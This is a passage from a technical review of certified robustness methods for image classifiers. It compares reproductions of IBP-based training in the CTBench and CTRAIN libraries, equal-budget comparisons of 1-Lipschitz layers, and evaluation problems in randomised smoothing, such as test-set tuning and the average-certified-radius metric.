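At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 5.4 points higher than that of the rebuilt CC-Dist, a lead the AD-CERT abstract highlights, but only 0.6 points higher than the published CC-Dist result. On Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT leads the rebuilt version by 4.1 points and is slightly behind the published result.

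The rebuilt version used settings chosen for AD-CERT, apart from one weight on Tiny ImageNet. The group notes that α and the ℓ1 penalty match those in De Palma's paper and considers the teacher the main remaining difference. They tested four teachers at 8/255, where CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged from 33.75% to 34.81%, so none closed the gap to the published result. They didn't run this test at 2/255 or on Tiny ImageNet, where the gaps are largest, and they acknowledge that further tuning might help.

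At 2/255, the rebuilt network's adversarial accuracy is 69.97%, close to the 70.71% of De Palma's network, so it is almost as hard to attack but much harder to certify. The obvious first step would be to put more weight on the IBP part of the loss. The same α can have a different effect in another codebase, for example because batch normalisation changes the width of the intervals. Both methods used the shared library's code and verifier, but the comparison was still unequal because only AD-CERT had been tuned for that library.

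MTL-IBP, which Mao and colleagues had already tuned in CTBench, was much easier to reproduce. At 8/255, three new runs by the Belfast group averaged 53.54% natural and 35.05% certified accuracy, both within 0.2 points of CTBench's own three-seed averages. De Palma's separate code gave 54.22% and 35.06%, so the agreement didn't depend on sharing a library.

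## CTRAIN: comparing methods across the whole accuracy trade-off

CTBench reports one network for each method and setting, chosen for its certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues argue that one network can't represent a method, because natural and certified accuracy conflict and each research group chooses how much of one to give up for the other. That choice can determine which method looks better.

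On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, MTL-IBP beats SABR by 0.9 points of natural accuracy and 0.4 points of certified accuracy in the original papers, and it also wins on both in CTBench. Yet one of the SABR networks that Kaulen and colleagues trained reaches 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy, while the MTL-IBP network with their highest natural accuracy reaches 81.54% and 62.82%. Reporting only these two networks would make SABR look better on both measures. Reporting each method's network with the highest certified accuracy would give 79.90% natural and 64.49% certified for SABR, and 79.10% and 64.61% for MTL-IBP, so either method could be called better depending on the measure.

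### Dominance and hypervolume

One network Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one. A network with accuracies (78, 63) dominates one with (74, 62), but neither (80, 60) nor (75, 64) dominates the other. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that no other network from that method dominates. Kaulen and colleagues draw one front per method, then compute a joint front from all the methods' networks and check which methods appear on it.

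Hypervolume measures a whole front with one number. With two accuracies, it is the area of the region that the front dominates, down to a chosen reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), a model with 80% natural and 60% certified accuracy covers a rectangle of 80 × 60 = 4,800. A model at (75, 64) adds a strip 75 wide and 4 high above that rectangle, which brings the total to 5,100. A third model at (78, 63) adds only the square between 75 and 78 natural accuracy and between 60 and 63 certified accuracy, which has an area of 9 and brings the total to 5,109.

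This measure increases much more when a new model extends a front than when it fills in the middle. A model at (81, 60) would add 60 to the original 5,100, although it improves on an existing model by only one point of natural accuracy.

The reference point can change which method has the larger hypervolume. At 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues list the accuracies of four IBP and five MTL-IBP networks. Measured from (0, 0), the IBP networks have a hypervolume of 2,150 and the MTL-IBP networks 2,089. Measured from (40, 25), the lowest accuracies that the search accepts at this radius, the IBP networks have 181 and the MTL-IBP networks 189. Kaulen and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by comparing methods by the fronts themselves and using hypervolume to guide the search and track its progress.

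### How the search works

The search runs separately for each method and setting. It tunes ten hyperparameters that all methods share, such as the learning rate, the ramp-up length and the training radius, plus those specific to each method, for a total of 12 for IBP, 13 for CROWN-IBP and 14 each for SABR and MTL-IBP. The ranges are wide (the learning rate can vary by a factor of 10,000), and the search starts from ten random configurations instead of published ones.

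For each configuration, the program trains a network and measures its two accuracies. Complete verification would take too long, so the program tries interval bounds first, then CROWN-IBP bounds on the images not yet certified, then CROWN on any that are left. The resulting certified accuracy is a lower bound on what a complete verifier would find.

Two Gaussian processes, one for each accuracy, then predict how untried configurations would perform. A Gaussian process is a statistical model built on the assumption that similar settings give similar results. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is greater for configurations further from those already tried.

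The program next trains the configuration with the largest expected gain in hypervolume. Suppose the front is again (80, 60) and (75, 64). One candidate is equally likely to reach (78, 63), which would add 9, or (76, 61), which would add 1, so its expected gain is 5. Another has a 10% chance of reaching (81, 64), which would add 84, and otherwise adds nothing. Its expected gain is 8.4, so the program trains this riskier candidate.

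Without constraints, such a search could spend much of its time on networks with high natural accuracy and almost no certified accuracy, because SABR and MTL-IBP turn into adversarial training when λ or α is small enough. Kaulen and colleagues therefore count a gain only if the network meets minimum accuracies. These are 60% natural and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 40% and 25% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 20% and 15% on Tiny ImageNet.

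Each run lasts 100 trials. The program does three runs with different seeds, in case a search gets stuck in one region, and merges their fronts. If more than five configurations remain, it groups those whose accuracies differ by less than 0.05 (presumably percentage points) and keeps a random one from each group. α,β-CROWN then verifies the remaining configurations, and the final front uses its results.

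Giving every method 300 trials is fairer than tuning by hand, but it doesn't guarantee equally good tuning. Methods with more settings have more combinations to explore, and some searches were still improving near the end. The last 25 trials per run raised the hypervolume by 2.9% for CROWN-IBP at 2/255 and by 2.0% for SABR on Tiny ImageNet, but didn't raise it for MTL-IBP at 2/255. CROWN-IBP and SABR might have gained more from a longer search.

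### Which method leads where

The table gives both ends of each front, with natural accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

| Setting | Method | Network with highest natural accuracy | Network with highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
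| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

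At the two small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP reach the joint front. SABR leads at high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues describe these strengths as complementary. The evidence for this is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is 1.8 points above SABR's. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead is only 0.12 points, or 12 images, which is well below Kaulen and colleagues' half-point threshold. SABR's lead at high natural accuracy is more convincing there. Its network with 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy is slightly ahead of MTL-IBP's 81.54% natural accuracy network on that measure and 1.3 points ahead of its 62.82% certified accuracy.

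The search limits may exaggerate the difference between SABR and MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet. Both MTL-IBP networks use α = 0.001, the smallest value allowed, and a smaller α would probably have raised natural accuracy and lowered certified accuracy. In De Palma's own code, MTL-IBP averaged 41.20% natural accuracy on this dataset, 1.4 points above the highest on CTRAIN's front. In part of the range where only SABR appears on the front, MTL-IBP may therefore be missing because the search did not allow a smaller α.

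At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the joint front. Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP and CROWN-IBP did best at high natural accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP did best at high certified accuracy, though the differences were modest throughout. They conclude that plain IBP, the oldest of the four, is state of the art at this radius when natural accuracy is the priority.

Among the listed networks, this advantage appears only above about 59% natural accuracy. Just below that, MTL-IBP's 58.82% natural and 32.55% certified accuracy compares well with IBP's 56.87% and 32.83%. The search could also mix the ordinary loss into the older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, through κ, which is a direct way to raise natural accuracy, but it gave the newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, no κ. Adding κ to the newer methods would show whether IBP's lead comes from IBP or from the ordinary loss.

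On MNIST at 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all reach the joint front, and their listed networks differ by at most 0.25 points in natural accuracy and 0.57 points in certified accuracy. IBP has the highest certified accuracy, 94.00%. Kaulen and colleagues urge researchers to treat reported advances on this benchmark with caution. In their results, CROWN-IBP is slightly behind, with natural / certified accuracies of 97.98 / 93.22 and 97.94 / 93.25, but CTBench's CROWN-IBP network reaches 98.48 / 93.90, so the search probably missed a good configuration.

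They also used incomplete verifiers to test two methods related to MTL-IBP, from the same paper by De Palma and colleagues. CC-IBP mixes the network's scores on attacked inputs with the interval bounds before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses instead of adding them. At 2/255, CC-IBP did better than MTL-IBP at high natural accuracy and worse at high certified accuracy, while Exp-IBP was slightly behind. At 8/255, the three were nearly equal, with MTL-IBP just ahead.

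The best network design can also depend on the trade-off. A wider CNN7 did very well at 2/255, as earlier work by Mao, Müller and colleagues had suggested. But when Kaulen and colleagues pooled five designs, more than half of the networks on SABR's front used the standard CNN7, mainly at high certified accuracy, and one network on each of the MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP fronts used the small CNN5. They verified these networks for only 300 seconds per image, which may favour smaller designs.

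### Why the conclusions differ from CTBench's

Both studies found little difference in certified accuracy between the methods at 8/255, but their natural accuracy results differ. Mao and colleagues report 48.51% natural and 35.28% certified accuracy for IBP, and 54.28% and 35.41% for MTL-IBP, so MTL-IBP seems to gain almost 6 points of natural accuracy without losing certified accuracy. In CTRAIN, IBP reaches 52.59% and 35.09%, and MTL-IBP 54.18% and 35.27%, which reduces the gain to 1.6 points.

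The tuning goal explains part of this. CTRAIN's IBP front also contains a network with 50.98% natural and 35.35% certified accuracy. A group tuning only for certified accuracy, as Mao and colleagues did, would choose it over the 52.59 / 35.09 network. Its certified accuracy is 0.26 points higher, though its natural accuracy is 1.6 points lower. But even this network beats CTBench's on both measures, so the wider search must have helped too, probably by allowing κ above 0.3.

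CTBench and CTRAIN disagree about SABR on Tiny ImageNet, and their different goals can't explain why. CTBench places SABR below CROWN-IBP. In CTRAIN, CROWN-IBP's best certified accuracy is almost unchanged at 22.20%, but SABR reaches 28.86%. SABR achieves this with λ = 0.002, a value that CTBench excluded by only allowing λ to increase.

CTRAIN's larger batches tend to lower accuracy, so its gains over CTBench came despite the batch size. The larger batches may be why CTRAIN rarely improved certified accuracy at 8/255, where its best SABR result is 0.4 points below CTBench's.

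The final verifiers also differ, but complete verifiers give results too similar to explain gaps of several points. The verifier used during tuning could matter more. CTRAIN's search relies only on proofs that incomplete verifiers can find, so it favours networks that are easy to verify, while CTBench's final choices depended on MN-BaB.

Kaulen and colleagues summarise their results by saying that earlier advances are less pronounced than assumed. That fits the results at 8/255 and on MNIST. It also fits CROWN-IBP at 2/255, whose gap to the best method in certified accuracy fell from 7.3 points in CTBench to 3.7. It doesn't fit plain IBP at the small radii, where the gap is slightly larger than in CTBench (8.6 points at 2/255 and 8.9 on Tiny ImageNet). In the body of the paper, they say that progress at small radii is larger than previously thought.

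### Tuning on the test images

Both groups tuned their settings on the same images they used for the final accuracies, which weakens both libraries' main results. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice "clearly problematic" and followed it only so that others could compare their results with earlier papers. To measure its effect on CIFAR-10, they set aside a random 20% of the training images, repeated the whole search using those images to measure accuracy, and ran complete verification on the test images.

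The fronts from tuning on the test set dominated the new ones for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations "substantially overestimated performance".

However, the experiment mixes selection bias with the effect of reduced training. Choosing configurations by their accuracy on the test images favors those that happen to suit these images. But setting aside 10,000 of the 50,000 training images also gives the networks fewer images to learn from and, with the same number of epochs and the same batch size, about a fifth fewer weight updates. Both reductions would probably lower accuracy even without selection bias.

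The usual remedy is to choose the settings on the held-out images, then retrain with those settings on all 50,000. Kaulen and colleagues do not mention retraining, and the tuning example in RWTH Aachen University's introduction to CTRAIN omits it. The example loads the network saved during the search, which never trained on the held-out images, and evaluates it directly on the test set. Most likely, nobody retrained the networks in the experiment.

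If we repeat the rough estimate for CTBench at 8/255 with 300 equally good configurations instead of 24, the selection bias is about 0.7 points. The real bias should be smaller, because most configurations in a search are far from the front. A gap in certified accuracy of much more than 0.7 points would therefore have to come mainly from the smaller training set.

Dominance shows which front is better, but not by how much. A front that is 0.1 points worse everywhere is dominated just as completely as one that is 3 points worse. The experiment therefore supports the claim that test-set tuning may inflate results, but not that it does so substantially.

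Retraining the selected configurations on all 50,000 images would remove the disadvantage in training data but introduce another difference, because the networks on the test-tuned fronts come from lucky runs, while retrained networks would have average luck. A fair test would retrain the selected configurations from both searches with several new seeds. Each front has around ten networks, so this would take much less training than the 300 trials of the original search.

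Even where the inflation cancels out between methods, it matters to anyone who wants to know how a network will perform on new data.

### What the comparison costs

The table adds up the hours that Kaulen and colleagues list for the four methods on CNN7. Each job used one Nvidia H100 GPU.

| Setting | Search (hours) | Complete verification (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 413 | 743 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 877 | 3,883 |
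| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1,253 | 1,605 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 5,397 | 1,714 |

The total is about 15,900 hours, or 1.8 years on one GPU, if the search figures cover all three runs. Search and verification each take about half of that overall, but verification takes 82% of the time on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and search takes 76% on Tiny ImageNet.

Kaulen and colleagues reply that their budget of 300 trials is comparable to earlier work, since CTBench needed up to 250 evaluations to find a single configuration. The figure of 250 matches the size of the full grid of MTL-IBP settings at 2/255, but Mao and colleagues narrowed the grid by hand and may have trained far fewer networks.

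They also tested ways to reduce computation. Shortening the verifier's time limit left the fronts nearly unchanged, so they recommend cutting verification time before cutting trials. Stopping after 50 trials per run usually gave a good approximation, but not always. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR's hypervolume (with accuracies written as fractions) was 0.103 after 50 trials and 0.112 after 100, while MTL-IBP's rose only from 0.113 to 0.114. Stopping at 50 trials would therefore have made SABR look clearly worse than MTL-IBP, although the two were almost equal after the full 100.

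Kaulen and colleagues accept that fair evaluation needs considerable computing power and may exclude groups without access to it. Someone who proposes one new method and compares it with existing fronts needs less. Based on the figures for MTL-IBP with the shorter time limits, a front for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 would take about 19 days on one H100, which a small group could manage. A front for Tiny ImageNet would take about 71 days, which would be a struggle for a group that size.

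In the longer term, they want researchers to develop training methods whose networks are quick to verify, instead of certifying a few more images through longer time limits. Their own search gives this idea some support. A front's hypervolume can't exceed its highest natural accuracy times its highest certified accuracy. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the search reached a hypervolume of 0.482, and the highest natural accuracy on the final front is 81.54%, so at least one network must have reached about 59% certified accuracy with incomplete verifiers alone. When they retrained MTL-IBP with its published settings, CROWN certified only 50.09%.

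Verification that takes less compute would favor some methods over others, though. At the end of the search at 2/255, MTL-IBP had a larger hypervolume than SABR, 0.482 against 0.475. These figures must come from incomplete verifiers, because the final networks cover more. After complete verification, the SABR networks that Kaulen and colleagues list cover 0.535 and the MTL-IBP networks 0.527. If incomplete verification became the standard, MTL-IBP would rank ahead of SABR on this measure, even though SABR is ahead for users who can run complete verification.

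Shorter time limits would also save little time on Tiny ImageNet, where training takes up most of the total. Making comparisons practical there would require faster training or a search that stops poor configurations early.

### The library and the released networks

In an earlier version, CTRAIN's tuning function searched for a single configuration rather than a front. It minimised the sum of the natural, adversarial and certified losses, with a default time limit of five days. Adding the losses together fixed the trade-off in advance, a practice that Kaulen and colleagues now criticise.

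Version 0.6.1 of CTRAIN, from September 2026, includes the search for Pareto fronts. RWTH Aachen University lists IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP among CTRAIN's training methods. A user wraps an ordinary PyTorch network in the class for the chosen method and trains it with a few lines of code. The same commands work for every method, and each method has its own predefined search ranges. The library can then attack the network with PGD or verify it with IBP, CROWN-IBP, CROWN or α,β-CROWN, though complete verification requires some packages that must be installed separately.

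CTRAIN allows users to tune on test data. The introduction to version 0.6.1 sets aside part of the training data for tuning, but the tuning tutorial in the documentation passes the MNIST test set to the search as validation data, then reports accuracy on the same images. The tutorial is only a short demonstration, with three trials of 14 epochs each, but a user who copies it for a longer search will repeat the practice that the paper warns against.

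Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, released 145 trained networks from the completely verified fronts. An accompanying file lists each network's training details, accuracies and a digital fingerprint for checking that the download is intact. CTRAIN can rebuild any of the networks from this information.

With access to the networks, other groups can run a different verifier on them, or record which images each network certifies and make paired comparisons that published percentages don't allow. They can also compare a new method's front with the existing ones without repeating thousands of hours of training.

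Such a comparison has two pitfalls. Kaulen and colleagues kept the time limits used in the paper, so α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image for the main CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet networks but only 300 for MNIST and the other network designs. The main fronts also come from tuning on the test images, so a new method tuned on held-out data, as good practice requires, would be at a disadvantage.

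## Controlled comparisons in randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks

CTBench and CTRAIN cover only methods built on IBP. Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomised smoothing are two other approaches to provable robustness. Neither needs a branch-and-bound verifier, so their results don't depend on a verifier's time limit, but published results for the same method still conflict, mostly for familiar reasons. Both usually certify ℓ2 perturbations, so their accuracies can't be compared with the ℓ∞ figures above.

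### How a Lipschitz-bounded network certifies an image

A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never moves its list of class scores more than L times as far. A change of size ε can then close the gap between the top two scores by at most √2 · L · ε, since the movement can lower one score while raising the other. The answer therefore holds up to a radius of

margin / (√2 · L).

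With L = 1 and a margin of 0.3, the radius is 0.21. A single run of the network gives the margin, so certification takes almost no computation. An ordinary network also has a constant L, but ordinary training doesn't control it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary network that has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image but loses all of it within a distance of 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of 0.24 for the same image.

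The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so designers usually make every layer 1-Lipschitz. This is hard for convolutions, and much of the research is about new ways to do it.

### Seven layers on one training budget

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, retrained networks with seven of these layers. BCOP, Cayley, SOC and LOT are orthogonal layers, which preserve distances. AOL rescales the weights so that the layer can't stretch any input, and CPL and SLL subtract a limited correction from their input. Prach and colleagues used the same architecture, loss and optimiser for every layer, and trained networks of four sizes (XS, S, M and L, from about 1.5 to 100 million parameters). Because some layers take far longer to compute than others, they fixed the training time at 2, 10 or 24 hours on one GPU instead of fixing the number of epochs.

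The *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* (2024) lists the results from the original papers. The table sets them beside the 24-hour results for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, using the model size with the highest certified accuracy for each layer. Each entry gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Layer | Published | Parameters, published | Equal budget | Size, equal budget |
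|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 76.4 / 61.9 | 24 million | 76.9 / 66.3 | M |
| CPL | 78.5 / 64.4 | 236 million | 76.8 / 65.2 | L |
| LOT | 76.8 / 64.4 | 27 million | 76.6 / 64.6 | S |
| SLL | 73.3 / 65.8 | 236 million | 75.3 / 62.8 | M |
| AOL | 71.6 / 64.0 | 136 million | 73.7 / 61.5 | L |
| BCOP | 72.1 / 58.2 | 2 million | 74.6 / 61.5 | L |
| Cayley | 75.3 / 59.1 | 2 million | 74.2 / 61.1 | S |

With an equal budget, SLL falls from first place to fourth and SOC rises from fifth to first. The gap between the best and worst layers shrinks from 7.6 points to 5.2. Network size explains some of the published gap, since the SLL network had more than 100 times as many parameters as the BCOP one. SOC's rise is less surprising because a later paper had already reached 67.0% with SOC layers and additional training techniques.

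SLL and AOL lost certified accuracy but gained about two points of natural accuracy, so part of their loss reflects a different trade-off between the two. Prach and colleagues also tuned every network for a radius of 36/255, which hurts SLL and AOL. At 108/255, the published SLL and AOL networks certify 51.3% and 49.0%, while no other network listed at that radius exceeds 38.3% without extra training data. A comparison tuned for the larger radius might therefore rank the layers differently. The team had no obvious reason to disadvantage AOL, which Prach helped invent.

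Equal training time also has a drawback, because it favours methods with faster code. In two hours, the medium-sized CPL network completes 522 epochs on CIFAR-10, while the medium-sized LOT network completes 11. LOT's certified accuracy falls from 64.6% at the small size to 58.7% at the medium size, probably because the larger network had too little training. A faster implementation of the same layer could change that result.

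The tuning was more even-handed than in most original papers. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, Prach and colleagues usually tried 16 random pairs of learning rate and weight decay. They chose the best pair using a held-out tenth of the training images, whereas the main results of CTBench and CTRAIN are affected by tuning on test images. Separate tuning matters because the layers need very different settings. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) uses a learning rate of 0.025 for AOL and 0.4 for CPL. However, each trial lasted two hours, and the best settings for a two-hour run may not be the best for a 24-hour run.

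No layer ranked first on every dataset. SOC also led on CIFAR-100, LOT led on Tiny ImageNet, and CPL led on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. BCOP came last on Tiny ImageNet but second on Imagenette. The results table doesn't include the spread between seeds, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

### What has changed since 2024

Brau and colleagues decline to rank the layers in their 2026 tutorial, because the best choice depends on memory, computation and the target radius. They refer readers to the 2024 comparison by Prach and colleagues, of which Brau was joint first author. Newer results are scattered, and at least one differs from that comparison, which left out the Sandwich layer because its gradients almost vanished in the deep architecture used. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025), Sandwich significantly beat all five alternatives on overall accuracy,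 so the 2024 failure may have been specific to that deep architecture.

Extra training data has become a larger source of disagreement between results than the layers. Brau and colleagues report that training on images generated by a diffusion model can add up to 8 points of certified accuracy. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that leading Lipschitz-based methods tend to underfit, and that robustness needs more capacity and data. Mao and colleagues found, by contrast, that published settings for IBP-based training often overfitted.

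Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) say in *Orthogonium* that competing convolutions are hard to benchmark without a common interface or test-bed. Their shared library of layers lets a user swap one layer for another in a line of code, but the user still chooses the architecture, schedule and tuning. Some of its layers differ from the original versions, which the library keeps in a separate module, so a paper has to state which version it used.

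Automatic tests in Orthogonium showed that the HouseHolder activation function, as originally coded, was √2-Lipschitz instead of 1-Lipschitz. In a network with ten such activations, the certified radii could be up to 32 times too large. Prach and colleagues had found a similar problem in the published code for the ECO layer and excluded the layer. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that LOT stopped being orthogonal when they replaced its identity initialisation with Kaiming initialisation.

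The power method, a common technique for estimating L, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates L and makes the radius too large. Brau and colleagues also describe a demonstration against the reference code of GloRo, another Lipschitz-based method. The code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

### How randomised smoothing certifies an image

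Randomised smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, and takes a majority vote. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p_A the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class. The vote can't change within a radius of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

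Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the program classifies N noisy copies and uses a lower bound on p_A that holds with a stated confidence, usually 99.9%. N limits the certified radius, much as a time limit restricts what a verifier can prove. Even if every copy receives the same class, the largest certifiable radius is about 1.5σ with 100 copies and 3.8σ with the usual 100,000.

Papers can also use different formulas for the certified radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares the formula above with one that also uses the runner-up's probability, p_B: (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.6 and p_B is 0.2, the simpler formula gives 0.13 and the other gives 0.27, before allowing for sampling error.

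### The case against average certified radius

Many smoothing papers summarise a network by its average certified radius (ACR), counting misclassified images as 0. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field should abandon ACR. Mao also led CTBench.

Sun and colleagues' simplest argument uses a classifier that always gives the same answer. On a test set with two equally common classes, it is right half the time, and on those images p_A is 1, so its ACR grows without limit as N increases. They compare it with a classifier that has p_A = 0.9 on every image, at σ = 1. The constant classifier has the higher ACR at N = 50 (0.565 to 0.544), the lower at N = 100 (0.750 to 0.756), and the higher again at N = 200 (0.913 to 0.909).

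Progress on easy images also raises ACR far more than progress on hard ones. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an image's radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Gaussian training adds noise to the training images, and CAT-RS is the best earlier method by ACR. Sun and colleagues built the third method to exploit the metric. This method discards hard training images, shows easy ones more often, and searches for noise that causes the network to misclassify them.

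| Method | ACR | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The method with the highest average certified radius (ACR) has the lowest accuracy at radii 0 and 0.25. Sun and colleagues accept that newer methods are far ahead of Gaussian training at large radii, but they object that a single average hides the loss at small radii. They surveyed 13 papers, ten of which claimed a new best result, and found that seven of those ten relied on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

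The paper's own method has a more secure lead in ACR at some noise levels than at others. At σ = 0.25, the main table gives it 0.564 against 0.562 for CAT-RS, but its average over three seeds is 0.561. At σ = 1.0, its average of 0.843 is clearly above CAT-RS's 0.815. The paper also gives two ACRs for Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, 0.562 in the main table and 0.525 in a later one, without explaining the difference.

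### Settings that vary, and the missing benchmark

Mao and colleagues warn that randomised smoothing papers differ in their networks, training procedures, hyperparameters and noise distributions, and suggest a shared library and benchmark like CTBench. The noise level alone can reverse a ranking. With Gaussian training, σ = 0.25 gives 81.3% accuracy at radius 0 and 0% at radius 1.0, while σ = 1.0 gives 51.5% at radius 0 and 23.8% at radius 1.0.

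The number of copies also affects the results for a fixed network. At σ = 1.0, Sun and colleagues' network certifies 36.5% of images at a radius of 0.5 with 100,000 copies. They calculate that it would certify 31.6% with 100 copies, even at a lower confidence of 99%.

Certifying 10,000 images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes a billion network evaluations, so researchers have a strong incentive to test on fewer images. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet table, 66 of the 74 nonzero accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 500 test images. Six of the eight exceptions are SmoothAdv results, so that method may have been tested on a different subset.

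Sun and colleagues propose reporting either the best certified accuracy at each radius across noise levels or the whole distribution of p_A, from which others can calculate results for any number of copies. They published these distributions for seven methods on CIFAR-10, all with the same network design. This is a useful start, but the tuning still differs because they used the original authors' trained networks where available.

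Randomised smoothing does not yet seem to have a full counterpart to CTBench. The 2023 benchmark by Li, Xie and Li covered randomised methods but is now old. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) includes randomised smoothing, but only for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, an unusual design that learns its activation functions.

### Which causes all three routes share

Network size, training length, uneven tuning and the chosen trade-off between accuracy and robustness affect results in all three approaches. Researchers set the trade-off through κ, λ or α in bound-based training, through σ in smoothing, and through the margin in the loss in Lipschitz-bounded networks. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) makes this choice visible by reporting two networks per task, one tuned for accuracy and one for robustness. Papers on methods other than IBP also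 copy baselines. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced CPL, retrained SOC and Cayley but quoted results for an improved SOC whose code was not yet public.

The effort spent on certification affects results for bound-based training and smoothing, but hardly affects them for Lipschitz-bounded networks, which need only one pass to certify an input. The schedule for raising ε, the looseness of the interval bounds, and the choice of images for computing batch-normalisation statistics during bound propagation cause differences only in bound-based training. Lipschitz-bounded designs generally avoid ordinary batch normalisation because its rescaling would violate the bound on L.

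The consequences of a coding mistake depend on the certification method. A mistake confined to bound-based training weakens the network but does not invalidate a later proof. Mistakes in training the base network for randomised smoothing are similarly safe, because the guarantee holds for any base network as long as the sampling and final calculation are correct. In a Lipschitz-bounded network, the guarantee depends on the layers themselves, so a missing factor of √2 in one of them can produce invalid certificates that look like an improvement.
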